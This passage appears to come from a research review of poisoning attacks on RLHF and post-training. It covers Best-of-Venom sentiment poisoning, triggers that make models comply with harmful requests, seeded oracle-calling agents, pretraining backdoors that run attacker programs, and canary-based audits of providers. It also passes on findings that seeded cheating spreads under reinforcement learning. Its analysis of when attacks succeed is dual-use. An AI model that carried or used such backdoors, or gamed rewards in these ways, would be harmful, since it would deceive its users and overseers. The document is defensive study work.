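Positive mentions spread quickly, and their rate ended above 99% in all six positive attacks on HH-RLHF. On SHP, it ended above 96% for Antifa, Pfizer and Planned Parenthood and at 93.4% for Shell, but reached 33.9% for Refugees and only 6.1% for Coca Cola. Even when the question was what size of breathing tube would fit a polar bear, the final Pfizer policy's output praised the company's vaccines and medicines several times.

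Negative mentions were harder to teach. The most successful of these attacks, against Planned Parenthood on HH-RLHF, ended at 75.2%, and five of the 12 ended at 3% or below. On HH-RLHF, the reward models for negative mentions were also weaker, probably because they had to overcome a stronger opposing preference.

### Where the 5.3% threshold comes from

Best-of-Venom looked for conditions that predicted success and found that every attack succeeded if the SFT model mentioned the name in the wanted sentiment more than 5.3% of the time. The paper infers that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably need a clean policy that already mentions the name at least that often.

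The results don't support treating a starting rate of 5.3% as the minimum for a successful attack, because six of the 12 attacks that started at or below it succeeded. All 12 that started above it also succeeded. The failed attack against Shell on SHP started at 5.3%. The table lists the 12 attacks that started at or below that rate, and its reward model column gives how often the model scored the poisoned answer above the originally preferred one.

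| Target | Dataset | After SFT | Reward model | After three rounds | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees, negative | HH-RLHF | 0.3% | 72.7% | 1.9% | No |
| Pfizer, negative | HH-RLHF | 0.6% | 77.1% | 0.6% | No |
| Coca Cola, negative | HH-RLHF | 0.8% | 71.4% | 11.2% | Yes |
| Shell, negative | HH-RLHF | 1.5% | 86.7% | 52.2% | Yes |
| Antifa, negative | HH-RLHF | 1.9% | 82.8% | 55.7% | Yes |
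| Planned Parenthood, negative | HH-RLHF | 2.4% | 91.9% | 75.2% | Yes |
| Planned Parenthood, negative | SHP | 2.7% | 80.4% | 1.2% | No |
| Refugees, negative | SHP | 3.0% | 88.4% | 16.4% | Yes |
| Refugees, positive | HH-RLHF | 3.1% | 95.4% | 99.7% | Yes |
| Coca Cola, positive | SHP | 3.2% | 94.0% | 6.1% | No |
| Coca Cola, negative | SHP | 3.8% | 87.1% | 2.8% | No |
| Shell, negative | SHP | 5.3% | 91.6% | 3.0% | No |

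The lowest starting rate from which an attack succeeded was 0.8%. The smallest rates are rough, because PaLM 2 judged sentiment and agreed with the researchers' own labels on only 80% of negative HH-RLHF answers. Still, the attacks that started at 1.5%, 1.9% and 2.4% all ended above 50%.

Best-of-Venom also reports that, with one exception, attacks succeeded only when the reward model scored the poisoned answer above the preferred one at least 82.8% of the time. The exception was the negative Coca Cola attack on HH-RLHF. This minimum fits the data better than the 5.3% minimum, since three of the four attacks with reward models below 82.8% failed. The other three failures, all on SHP, had reward models at 87.1%, 91.6% and 94.0%, so a strong reward model did not guarantee success.

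Two attacks in the table had similar starting rates and reward model scores but very different results. Positive mentions of Refugees on HH-RLHF rose from 3.1% to 99.7%, with a reward model score of 95.4%. Positive mentions of Coca Cola on SHP rose only from 3.2% to 6.1%, with a reward model score of 94.0%. Something other than the starting rate and the reward model score therefore made the difference.

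In the less successful attacks, the reward model did not consistently rank answers containing the name near the top. Baumgärtner and colleagues suspect that the policy's mentions of the name earned less of the bonus because they differed from those in the PaLM 2 answers on which the reward model had trained. A test on PaLM 2 answers would not reveal this problem.

The 5.3% threshold is also hard to separate from sentiment. Ten of the 12 attacks that started above it aimed for positive mentions, and ten of the 12 that started at or below it aimed for negative ones. Positive mentions may have been easier to reinforce for some reason other than their higher starting rates.

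It is unclear what the 5.3% measures. Best-of-Venom describes it as how often the SFT model samples the name, but it appears in an appendix list where at least the final-round figures are for the top-ranked of 32 answers. The SFT figures may have been computed the same way, since some are about six times the share of poisoned answers in the fine-tuning data, which is easier to explain if the reward model had already chosen among 32 answers. In that case, the rate for a single answer could be as low as 0.17%, because at that rate the name appears at least once in 5.3% of groups of 32. The threshold would then depend on the poisoned reward model as well as the policy.

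### Could an attacker poison only the reward model?

None of the 24 attacks combined a poisoned reward model with a clean SFT model. The appendices list how often each poisoned policy mentions its target but give no rates for clean models, so readers cannot tell which of the six names would have met the proposed threshold without SFT poisoning.

A rough calculation suggests that a name could be much rarer than 5.3% and still appear in the sampled answers. In the public dataset used by Fu and colleagues, 38 of 160,800 preferred answers mention Starbucks. One round of best-of-32 on HH-RLHF draws about 1.4 million answers, so a policy that mentioned a name at the same rate would write it about 330 times. If all these mentions had the sentiment the attacker wanted and the reward model always ranked them first, they would make up about 0.8% of the answers selected for fine-tuning. The attack could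 then grow stronger over the next few rounds.

That calculation assumes the policy can write the name wherever the reward model would favor it. During best-of-32, the policy sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens at each position. A clean policy might have "Coca" among them after "a glass of", but probably not in advice about moisturizer. Fine-tuning on poisoned answers could move "Coca" into the top 40 in such places. The average mention rate wouldn't show this, because a clean policy could mention Coca Cola fairly often but only in answers about drinks.

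A clean policy may also mention the name in a style that the reward model didn't learn to score highly. A neutral remark about Pfizer in an answer about vaccines has little in common with the enthusiastic asides that earned high reward. Fine-tuning on the poisoned answers taught the policy both to mention the name and to do so enthusiastically. An attack on the reward model alone might therefore fail even for a name that appears in more than 5.3% of answers.

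The closest test of a response-side pattern with an unpoisoned policy used formatting instead of names. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) started with 71,600 comparisons from which they had removed every example with bold text or lists. They then added pairs of answers that were identical except that the preferred one had the formatting. Adding 0.7% list pairs raised how often the reward model chose the version with a list from 51.0% to 77.5%. Adding the same share of bold pairs raised how often it chose the version with bold text from 57.5% to 88.0%.

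They then trained Llama-3-8B-SFT, which had seen none of the added pairs, using a reward model biased toward bold text and lists. Both formats became more common in the model's answers after PPO, and also after repeated rounds of DPO in which the policy wrote new answers each round and the reward model ranked them. Both methods had a stronger effect than a single pass of DPO on answers from the starting model, using the same total number of prompts. The first round of repeated DPO, with 20,000 prompts, produced about as much formatting as the single pass with 60,000. Later rounds added more because the policy was sampling the rewarded formats more often.

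This shows that an attacker doesn't always have to seed the policy. But lists, unlike a rare name, are already common. They appear in 38.8% of the preferred answers in one dataset of real chatbot conversations that Zhang and colleagues examined. The planted bias also may not explain the whole increase, because in a separate experiment with another Llama model, both formats became more common even with the reward model trained without the added pairs.

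A second experiment did compare poisoning each stage alone with poisoning both, but it used a prompt-side trigger, "I need an honest answer, no games". The payload was compliance with harmful requests. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Replacing 90 of the refusals (2%) with harmful answers to triggered prompts made the SFT models comply with over 90% of triggered requests.

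PPO with a clean reward model brought that rate back to nearly zero. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's comparisons while leaving the fine-tuning data clean also produced almost no harmful compliance. When the researchers poisoned both stages, the backdoor survived PPO in all but the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters.

Rando and Tramèr say that the SUDO attack also works with benign fine-tuning data, but Sanderson and colleagues found almost no effect at the same 5% poisoning rate. One likely reason is that their SFT models had been trained on thousands of refusals and rarely complied with harmful requests, so PPO had few harmful answers to reinforce. Rando and Tramèr's SFT model was less thoroughly trained to refuse.

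Results with DPO, which needs no sampling, also suggest that PPO fails because the model doesn't discover the payload. Poisoning 2% of the comparisons, and none of the fine-tuning data, made the 1.7-billion-parameter model comply with every triggered request. But that model resisted PPO even after fine-tuning had given it the backdoor, so a failure to discover the payload can't be the whole explanation. It is also unclear which model was used to test reward model poisoning alone. The chart's caption names the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but the chart shows the combined attack succeeding, which according to the text did not happen with that model.

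### Separate data as a defense

In ordinary RLHF, one public preference dataset may supply both the fine-tuning answers and the reward model's comparisons. Baumgärtner and colleagues propose taking them from different sources, or at least taking the comparisons from a trusted source.

Best-of-Venom bases this on a re-ranking test. The poisoned policies again wrote 32 answers to each prompt, but a clean reward model chose the best one. After supervised fine-tuning and after the first round of best-of-32, the clean model rarely chose an answer with the target name, even when the poisoned reward model would have. It often chose such answers only once most of the 32 contained the name.

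The test supports keeping the reward model clean, but the researchers never trained a policy on the clean reward model's choices. The policies in the later rounds were saturated with the name because the poisoned reward model had kept selecting it. Using a clean reward model from the start would probably have prevented most of that. However, the clean SHP reward model often preferred PaLM 2's poisoned answers to the original ones, so training with a clean reward model won't necessarily eliminate mentions of the name.

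Sanderson and colleagues ran the missing PPO experiments for a prompt-side trigger, and there the clean reward model did remove the backdoor. They also tested the case where different attackers reach the two datasets, putting one trigger in 1% of the refusals used for fine-tuning and a different one in 3% of the reward model's comparisons. After PPO, the fine-tuning trigger had no measurable effect on Llama 3, and the reward model's trigger had almost none. If the two datasets come from separate sources, an attacker therefore has to corrupt both with the same trigger.

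An extra stage of clean training also helped. Running DPO on clean comparisons after fine-tuning and before PPO largely suppressed the fine-tuning backdoor, and PPO with the poisoned reward model did not restore it. However, a backdoor planted later, during the DPO stage, survived PPO with a poisoned reward model.

Separation works by removing the seeding, so it gives much less protection when the policy already writes the pattern, as with lists and bold text. The attacker then needs only the reward model. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes BadReward, an attack on text-to-image models that targets the preference data instead of the fine-tuning data. It notes that developers filter preference data for clear preferences, good text and variety, and that these filters would not exclude BadReward's poisoned pairs.

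Developers could also look for a planted name by counting the names in the data. Baumgärtner and colleagues argue that filters and clustering would struggle to find their poisoned answers, which closely resemble the originals in wording and meaning. But the attack put the same name into 1,000 answers added to HH-RLHF's fine-tuning data, or more than one in 50. Listing the names that appear more often in preferred answers than in comparable text would probably have exposed it, although an attacker could respond by using several names or a pattern that is harder to count.

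## Behavioral canaries: a document trigger tied to a response pattern

A planted pattern can also help catch a provider that breaks its own rules. Several AI companies say they don't train by default on documents their business customers upload, but customers can't see the training data. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) proposes a harmless backdoor as a test. An auditor puts a secret marker in some documents and, when rating answers about those documents, gives better ratings to the ones that contain an odd pattern. If the provider then trains on these documents, the new model should be more likely to write the pattern when a document contains the marker.

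This design combines the two kinds of trigger: a marker in the input, like SUDO, and a pattern in the answer, like a brand name in Best-of-Venom. The pattern earns extra reward only when the marker is present. The auditor supplies the marker, but the policy still has to sample the pattern before reinforcement learning can reward it.

### The marker, the instruction and the pattern

Each canary changes the document, the query and the answer in an ordinary exchange. Near the start of the document, the auditor inserts a marker such as "[Protocol Marker: X]", where X is a random string. At the end of the query, the auditor adds an instruction to insert a pattern after the first clause of the answer if the document contains the marker. The pattern is a row of emojis, a run of punctuation such as "!?!?!?", or a string of random capital letters such as ZXYPRKLMQST, which Chen and colleagues call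 a signature. The pattern comes early in the answer because their policies generated at most 32 tokens during PPO and 64 during GRPO.

An auditor can't write the service's answers, so in a real audit the instruction would have to get the deployed model to produce the pattern. The auditor would then rate the result. In the experiments, the researchers inserted the pattern directly into the training answers.

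They also simulated the ratings. A program first deleted anything that looked like a canary, then checked the answer's format and its overlap with the document. It approved better answers 60% of the time and worse ones 40%. If the document contained the marker, the program raised the chance of approval by up to 10 percentage points for answers with the pattern and lowered it for answers without it. A running correction kept the average rating about equal for marked and unmarked documents, so the marker alone did not raise ratings.

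These numbers roughly indicate how much bias the reward model should learn. It trained on approvals and disapprovals, so its score behaves like the log-odds of approval, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of approval and the chance of disapproval. Going from 60% to 70% adds 0.44 to the log-odds, and going from 40% to 50% adds 0.41.

### Detecting the policies that trained on documents

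Chen and colleagues simulated honest and dishonest providers on two public datasets, RepliQA (questions about documents) and QMSum (summaries of meetings). For each dataset they trained 100 policies. In half of the runs, they trained the reward model and the policy with the documents. In the other half, the compliant runs, they used only the queries, answers and ratings. Canaries made up 1% of the examples. They report adding the canaries before removing the documents, so even the compliant policies trained on queries that named the marker. A difference between the two groups should therefore come from the documents.

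The test used documents that no policy had trained on. The researchers took an ordinary answer, cut it off where the pattern would appear, and measured the log-probability of the pattern with and without the marker in the document. The query did not include the instruction. The policy's score is the average difference between the two log-probabilities.

| Measure | RepliQA | QMSum |
|---|---|---|
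| AUROC | 0.756 | 0.762 |
| Document-trained policies detected at a 10% false-positive rate | 67% | 60% |
| Reward model's bias, in reward points | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Policy's shift, in nats | about 0.08 | about 0.12 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen document-trained policy scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant one, so guessing gives 0.5. Without canaries, the audit scored close to 0.5. The canaries did not make the policies visibly worse at their task. On RepliQA, a measure of word overlap with the reference answers was 0.253 with canaries and 0.254 without.

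The detection rate is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 33% to 77% for RepliQA. The rate was about the same whether the researchers allowed 1% or 10% false positives, and they infer that some document-trained policies carry a strong signal while others look just like compliant ones. But each dataset had only 50 compliant policies, so a single false alarm is a 2% false positive rate, and the 1% threshold allows no false alarms.

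An alarm's reliability also depends on how common violations are. On RepliQA, 87% of alarms would be correct if half of all providers trained on documents, but only 43% would be correct if one in ten did.

A real auditor would also have to choose the alarm threshold without 50 compliant models for comparison. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a related audit that compares a model with its checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, but outsiders rarely have that checkpoint. An auditor could instead generate several markers, upload only one, and check whether it has a larger effect than the others, though Chen and colleagues did not test this.

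They also tested an ordinary canary, a random string hidden in the document, by looking for signs that the policy had memorized it. The AUROC was 0.537, close to guessing. This is unsurprising because reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and the string was only in the input. However, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) found that open models readily repeat post-training data, including data from reinforcement learning.

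### Why the audit doesn't count visible patterns

A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a shift of 0.08 nats makes the pattern about 8% more probable. A policy that writes the signature once in a million answers without the marker would write it about 1.08 times in a million with the marker, a difference too small for anyone reading the answers to notice.

Counting could detect the shift only with a huge number of samples. To separate two rates that differ by 8% by two standard errors, an auditor needs to see the pattern about 1,200 times without the marker and slightly more often with it. If the pattern appears in 1% of answers, that takes about 120,000 answers with the marker and as many without. If it appears in one in a million, it takes 1.2 billion of each. Measuring the log-probability takes only one run of the model on each version of the text, even if the model would never write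 the pattern in practice. It can therefore reveal a change in a policy whose visible behavior is still clean, provided the auditor knows which string to measure.

The weak point is access to log-probabilities. Chen and colleagues note that some commercial interfaces report them but may not always do so. In a 2026 thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes an error message stating that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. Interfaces that do report them often list only the few most likely tokens at each position, which would seldom include the letters of a random signature.

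### How much of the reward reached the policy?

The reward model's bias is the score it gives an answer with the pattern when the document has the marker, minus the score it gives the same answer when the document doesn't. The measured biases, 0.48 and 0.53, are slightly larger than the 0.41 to 0.44 expected from the ratings. So the reward model fully learned the association between the marker and the pattern, while the policy learned it less fully, as in the SUDO experiment.

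Chen and colleagues divide the policy's shift by the reward model's bias and get 17% for RepliQA and 23% for QMSum. They call reinforcement learning a "lossy transmission" process that passes on about a fifth of the signal. However, the shift is a log-probability and the bias is a reward, so the ratio is not a share of one quantity. If the developers multiplied every reward and the KL penalty's strength β by ten, the best policy would not change, but the reward model's bias on RepliQA would rise from 0.48 to 4.8, and the same shift of 0.08 nats would appear to be only 1.7% of the signal.

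The conversion from reward to log-probability depends on β. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) explains that, at the best policy under a KL penalty, an answer's log-probability has moved by its reward divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt. Chen and colleagues used a β of 0.04 for GRPO and 0.01 for PPO. If the constant is about the same with and without the marker, a bias of 0.48 corresponds to a shift of 12 nats for GRPO and 48 for PPO, ignoring GRPO's rescaling of rewards. A shift of 12 nats would make the pattern about 160,000 times as probable. The measured shift was 0.08 nats, less than 1% of the 12 nats calculated for GRPO.

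This casts doubt on the KL penalty as an explanation for the loss, though Chen and colleagues say the two are consistent. At a β of 0.04, a shift of 0.08 nats lowers an answer's score by only 0.003 points, while the pattern raises it by about 0.48, so the penalty would have allowed a far larger change. More likely, training stopped long before the policy reached that point. The policy made one pass over the data, only one prompt in 100 carried the marker, and, as the gradient argument implies, the reward acted only on answers in which the pattern appeared.

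### How rare should the pattern be?

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues describe a tradeoff in how common the response pattern should be. If it is very rare, such as a single unusual Unicode symbol, the policy almost never samples it, so training can't reinforce it. If it is common, such as the word "VERIFIED:", the reward model has trouble learning to score it higher only when the marker is present, so the signal is weak. They recommend random capital letters as a middle ground.

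In their comparison, signatures did have the largest effect, followed by emojis, with punctuation well behind. This seems at first to contradict the argument about discovery, because an 11-letter random string is far from a middling choice. Even if a model were already writing 11 random capitals, there would be about 3.7 quadrillion possible strings.

The instruction resolves the conflict because it contains the pattern. The policy only has to copy it, so a string that almost never appears in ordinary answers can become common in the training samples. Chen and colleagues recommend imperative wording ("you MUST begin your answer with") for this reason. The pattern's rarity then does little to hinder discovery and still helps the reward model distinguish it from normal text. Chen and colleagues also ensure that the marker and the pattern share no text. Otherwise, the policy could learn to copy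 part of the marker from the document instead of learning the link between the two.

The ranking of the three patterns supports the tradeoff less strongly than it seems to. The researchers don't report how often the policies sampled each pattern, so emojis and punctuation may have done worse for some other reason, such as length. The score adds up the log-probabilities of all the pattern's tokens, and a random string usually breaks into many tokens. If each of eight tokens became 1% more probable, the total would rise by about 0.08 nats.

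In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) found a similar tension in supervised fine-tuning when they looked for traces of ordinary canaries in text that a fine-tuned model had generated. The more surprising a canary was, the better the model memorized it, but the less it influenced what the model wrote. Their best canaries began like normal text, so that the model would begin writing the same way, and ended with something unusual. In Chen and colleagues' audit, the model doesn't have to reach the pattern on its own, because the scoring places it at exactly the point where the pattern would come next.

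### How often should the instruction work?

An instruction can also work too well. Since GRPO compares answers within a group, the policy learns about the pattern only when some answers in the group have it and others don't. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give the chance of such a mixed group as

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G,

where p is the chance that one answer succeeds and G is the size of the group. Chen and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt. If the policy follows the instruction half the time, 99% of the groups are mixed. If it follows the instruction 99% of the time, only 8% are. At a rate of one in 1,000, fewer than 1% are.

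In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) aimed to make the model produce a false statement half the time. Their attacker is an ordinary user who can write prompts and vote answers up or down. The prompt asks the model to flip a coin and give a true statement for one result and a false one for the other, and the user upvotes the false one. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model produced the false statement 47% of the time.

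The researchers then trained a similar model, Zephyr, on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them poisoned. Some of the poisoned examples contained the claim that an invented animal called a wag exists. When the researchers later asked about wags without the coin flip, the model chose the false statement in 51% of multiple-choice tests, up from 5% before training. Adding the question "What is a Wag?" to the poisoned prompts raised this to 65%. But the claim hardly appeared when the model had to write its own answer. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the model made the claim only 16% of the time. The canary also showed up more clearly when the test supplied the text than when the model had to produce it.

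These experiments trained on stored answers, with no reward model and no new sampling, so they don't show how PPO would have behaved.

### What happens when the instruction is gone?

The instruction may get the pattern into early samples but then prevent the policy from learning it. If the prompt tells the model to write the pattern, the model can earn the reward by following instructions better, without linking the marker to the pattern.

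Xia and colleagues measure this problem for hints that help a model solve hard mathematics questions. They define a successful answer's hint reliance as its log-probability with the hint minus its log-probability without it. They prove that the success rate without the hint is at least e^(−reliance) times the rate with it, where reliance is averaged over the successful answers. A hint such as "try factoring the left-hand side" has low reliance because the model might have tried factoring without it. The canary's instruction has very high reliance. If it raises the pattern's probability from one in a quadrillion to one half, the reliance is at least about 34 nats, and the bound guarantees almost nothing about how often the pattern appears without the instruction.

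In some supervised fine-tuning experiments, behavior that models learned under an instruction mostly disappeared when the instruction was removed. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a backdoor in which a trigger led to insecure code. They trained some models with a system prompt stating that the model had an unusual behavior whenever the user's message contained an unusual token. Once they removed the prompt, the trigger had much less effect on these models. The canary's instruction describes its backdoor even more precisely than that prompt did.

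*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a formula for the effect. When a model trains on the same answers with an instruction in the prompt, the reward that remains to be learned is the original reward minus

β × ln( probability of the answer with the instruction / probability without it ).

If β is 0.1 and the instruction makes an answer 1,000 times as probable, this removes 0.69 points. The formula assumes a fixed set of training answers, as in DPO. In PPO or GRPO, the bonus for the pattern stays the same no matter how common the instruction makes the pattern, so the instruction may not cancel as much of the learning.

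Results from reinforcement learning are mixed. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that training with an instruction to cheat suppressed later cheating only partially and inconsistently. *POPE* (2026) gave a model partial solutions to hard problems and found that learning carried over to solving them unaided when the aided answers overlapped with what the model would write on its own. Telling the model not to restate the partial solution helped it solve more problems with that aid but fewer without it. A random signature has almost no overlap with what a policy writes unaided.

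The effect may be weaker in the policy than in the reward model partly because the instruction was left out at test time. Chen and colleagues could check this by testing the same policies with the instruction included. If the shift were large with the instruction and small without it, that would mean PPO and GRPO had passed on the preference but tied it to the instruction.

### How many canaries have to survive?

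The effect shrank as canaries became rarer. It was clear at 1% of the examples and weaker at 0.5%. At 0.1% it was close to zero and varied a lot between runs, so the audit could no longer detect anything. Chen and colleagues suggest there is a threshold below which the signal doesn't get through, although a steady decline into the noise would look much the same.

The choice of algorithm mattered less. GRPO had a slightly larger average effect than PPO, but the difference was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.09). That doesn't prove the two are equal, and the runs also differed in learning rate and β.

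It is unclear whether an auditor needs canaries to make up a certain share of the training data or just needs a certain number of them. Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, the model still chose the false claim 73% of the time when clean examples outnumbered poisoned ones by 100 to 1. They suggest that clean feedback on unrelated topics does little to cancel the poison. If that also held for canaries, a larger training set would not hide them, but Chen and colleagues report only the effect of changing the share.

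One percent of a dataset can be a manageable number of canaries. Chen and colleagues cite reinforcement learning datasets of about 31,000 and 144,000 examples, for which an auditor would need 310 or 1,440 canaries. That many must remain after the provider removes duplicates, filters for quality and draws a sample. If only one in five remains, the auditor has to create five times as many.

Chen and colleagues assume, without testing, that their canaries survive data filtering. They describe the canaries as human-like text that should pass filters for duplicates and improbable wording. The documents may well pass, but a filter for improbable wording is designed to catch strings like ZXYPRKLMQST in the answer, and an instruction to insert one would look suspicious to anyone who read the query. The emojis would be easier to miss, but their effect was weaker.

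User ratings are used in reinforcement learning in practice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal. Because so many users vote, a few hundred ratings from one auditor would probably be far less than 0.1% of the total.

Chen and colleagues also used small policies, Gemma with 2 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion, and found no significant difference between them. A larger model would probably follow the instruction more reliably. That could make the pattern easier to sample, but if nearly every answer contained it, GRPO could have too few answers without it for comparison.

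## Planting the pattern in the policy before reinforcement learning

In the canary experiments, the training answers contained a rare pattern that depended on an instruction in the prompt. An attacker who can alter data from an earlier training stage can make the policy sometimes produce the pattern without any instruction. Baumgärtner and colleagues did this by adding their poisoned answers to the fine-tuning data, but they also poisoned the reward model. Later experiments seeded a behavior and then trained with an ordinary reward, so they give a better idea of what seeding can do by itself.

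### A planted habit that ordinary reward spread

In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) poisoned the supervised fine-tuning of agents built on Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5. An agent is a language model that can call outside tools while it works on a task. The poisoned examples trained the agents to send problems to an attacker-controlled answer service, called an oracle. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 0% to 0.2%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 40% to 98% on inputs like those in the training set, and to 13% to 30% on held-out tests.

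The attacker did not change the reinforcement learning data, the reward function or the training loop. The oracle can return the right answer every time, so an agent that calls it earns more reward than one that attempts the problem and sometimes fails. The reward is also accurate, since the rewarded answers are correct. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of seeding and does not demonstrate a reward model backdoor.

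The advantage of calling the oracle depends on how good the agent already is. Let s be the share of problems it solves unaided and q the probability that it calls the oracle. Its average reward is q + (1 − q)s, which increases with q at a rate of 1 − s, so calling the oracle acts like a bonus of 1 − s in the gradient formula for a rewarded pattern. The bonus is 0.7 for an agent that solves 30% of the problems alone and 0.1 for one that solves 90%. The pressure to call the oracle is strongest on hard problems and weakens as the agent gets better at the task, so conditions are best for this attack when a developer trains on problems far beyond the agent's ability.

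The oracle also lets the attacker supply text during reinforcement learning, which is normally impossible. Zhang found that the oracle's replies could instill biases, such as a preference for a brand, that remained after deployment even when the agent made no tool calls. The reward did not depend on the brand, so the preference presumably spread because it came with correct answers, much as the traits studied by Soubki and colleagues became more common because they correlated with reward.

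Guard models, which screen inputs and outputs for harmful content, did not flag the attack. Language models acting as auditors reached a precision of only 4.5% even after repeated prompt refinement, so about 21 of every 22 alarms were false. Zhang recommends monitoring behavior during and after reinforcement learning. Counting calls to each outside service might help, since growth from 0.2% to 40% would be obvious in a plot.

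### How a rate near zero becomes many successes

If the policy calls the oracle in 0.2% of its answers, a test on 500 prompts would produce about one call, which is easy to dismiss as a stray error. At the same rate, a training run of 100,000 answers would produce about 200 calls, and each rewarded call makes the next one more likely.

Training logs in *Primitives and Paths* (2026) give a real example of rare successes that a held-out test missed. The researchers trained models on two skills separately, then tested them on tasks that combined the two. Before reinforcement learning, none of the models solved any held-out task, but one of them, a Gemma model, solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts per prompt, or 128,000 attempts in total.

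In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many successes a run needs, using a puzzle world where a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. They trained small language models from scratch on games they had written, so they could control how often a model would switch to the hammer. They then trained the models with a version of GRPO.

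A group of attempts can teach the model to switch only if at least one attempt uses the hammer and wins. The researchers used the starting model to calculate how many such groups to expect in each run, and across 400 runs this number predicted which runs would learn to switch. One run in ten learned when about 10 such groups were expected, half learned when 35 were expected, and nine in ten learned when 80 were expected.

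The number of groups mattered more than the number of winning attempts, because a second winner in the same group adds little. Nine of ten runs learned to switch when the researchers divided the 102,400 attempts into groups of 4, but only one did when they divided the same number into groups of 256.

By this measure, a starting rate of 0.2% can be plenty. In a run of 100,000 answers in groups of 16, about 197 groups would contain at least one call to the oracle. At 0.02%, about 20 would, and most runs would probably fail. The comparison is loose because the puzzle models had at most 85 million parameters and the threshold varied with the learning rate, the optimizer and the size of the model. The agent also learns nothing from a group if it solves the problem in every attempt, with or without the oracle.

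Longer training can make up for a weak seed. When the switch was rare enough in the pretraining games, none of 90 runs learned it, and training removed between a quarter and a half of the small probability the models had given the hammer. At one of these low rates, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch when given four or eight times as much training. A weak seed that fades in a short run may therefore still lead the model to learn the switch in a longer one, and a developer who tests only the short run would see a safe model.

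### How much seeding is enough?

The number of planted examples can be small, but some experiments found a minimum. *Primitives and Paths* added examples of combined tasks to the training of a model that had learned only one of the two skills. With 100 examples, reinforcement learning still produced no improvement. With 300, the model began to solve some of the tasks, and GRPO raised its success rate. An attacker who stopped at 100 would have had no effect and could not have told how close the attack was to working.

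*Countdown-Code* tested contamination that a developer might introduce by accident, since developers often generate fine-tuning data with another model, which may cheat. When as little as 1% of the fine-tuning examples showed a model cheating to obtain reward, the behavior resurfaced during reinforcement learning, which amplified it and spread it beyond the original tasks.

A seed can work even if its answer is wrong. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) used arithmetic puzzles to study useful habits such as backtracking, which means abandoning a failed approach and trying another. Fine-tuning on examples of backtracking let small Llama and Qwen models improve substantially during later reinforcement learning. A Llama model also improved when the examples showed the habits but ended in wrong solutions. Once the policy tries a behavior, reinforcement learning can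 strengthen it where it earns reward. Checking fine-tuning examples for correct answers would therefore not reliably remove an attacker's seed.

Distillation also requires the target behavior to reach a minimum frequency when the student model writes its own answers. In *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026), a backdoored teacher passed on a tendency to refuse when an image contained a trigger. With few triggered images in the training data, the student was initially so unlikely to refuse that the attack's success rate stayed near zero for the whole run. When refusals were common enough to appear in the student's own answers, the teacher's feedback reinforced them and the backdoor grew quickly. Training the student directly on the teacher's refusals avoided the slow start.

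### When the planted behavior earns no extra reward

Reinforcement learning doesn't amplify every planted behavior. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) planted a backdoor much earlier, in the pretraining data. The team trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then turned the models into agents using only clean data. The payload was a command that runs an attacker's program on the user's computer. One trigger was a rare string, and the other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear without any action by the attacker.

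Two other experiments planted backdoors shortly before reinforcement learning. *Kerkoporta* (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to plant them in coding agents. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) inserted backdoors and then applied clean fine-tuning, which weakened the backdoors before reinforcement learning began. The table gives the attack success rates just before and after reinforcement learning.

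| Experiment | Model size | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, file path | 4B | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Hu and colleagues, rare string | 4B | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| *Kerkoporta* | 4B | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| *Kerkoporta* | 9B | 84.1% | 83.8% |
| *Backdoor Persistency* | 3B | 8% | 7% |
| *Backdoor Persistency* | 7B | 20% | 20% |
| *Backdoor Persistency* | 30B | 7% | 8% |

The rates hardly changed, compared with a rise of at least 40 percentage points in Zhang's experiment, probably because these payloads did not help the agent complete its training tasks. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents never produced the payload on ordinary shell tasks, so if the training tasks were similar, there were no examples of the payload for reinforcement learning to make more or less likely.

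In a second setting, *Backdoor Persistency* reports increases from 6% to 12% and from 34% to 42%. These increases could easily be due to chance if the attack test used 100 prompts, as the clean comparison did.

Hu and colleagues' figures also count an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts produces the payload. For the rare string, 10.5% on this measure could mean a single-attempt rate as low as 0.35%. They chose the measure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. A payload produced in 0.35% of attempts would likewise have many chances to earn reward during training if it ever became useful.

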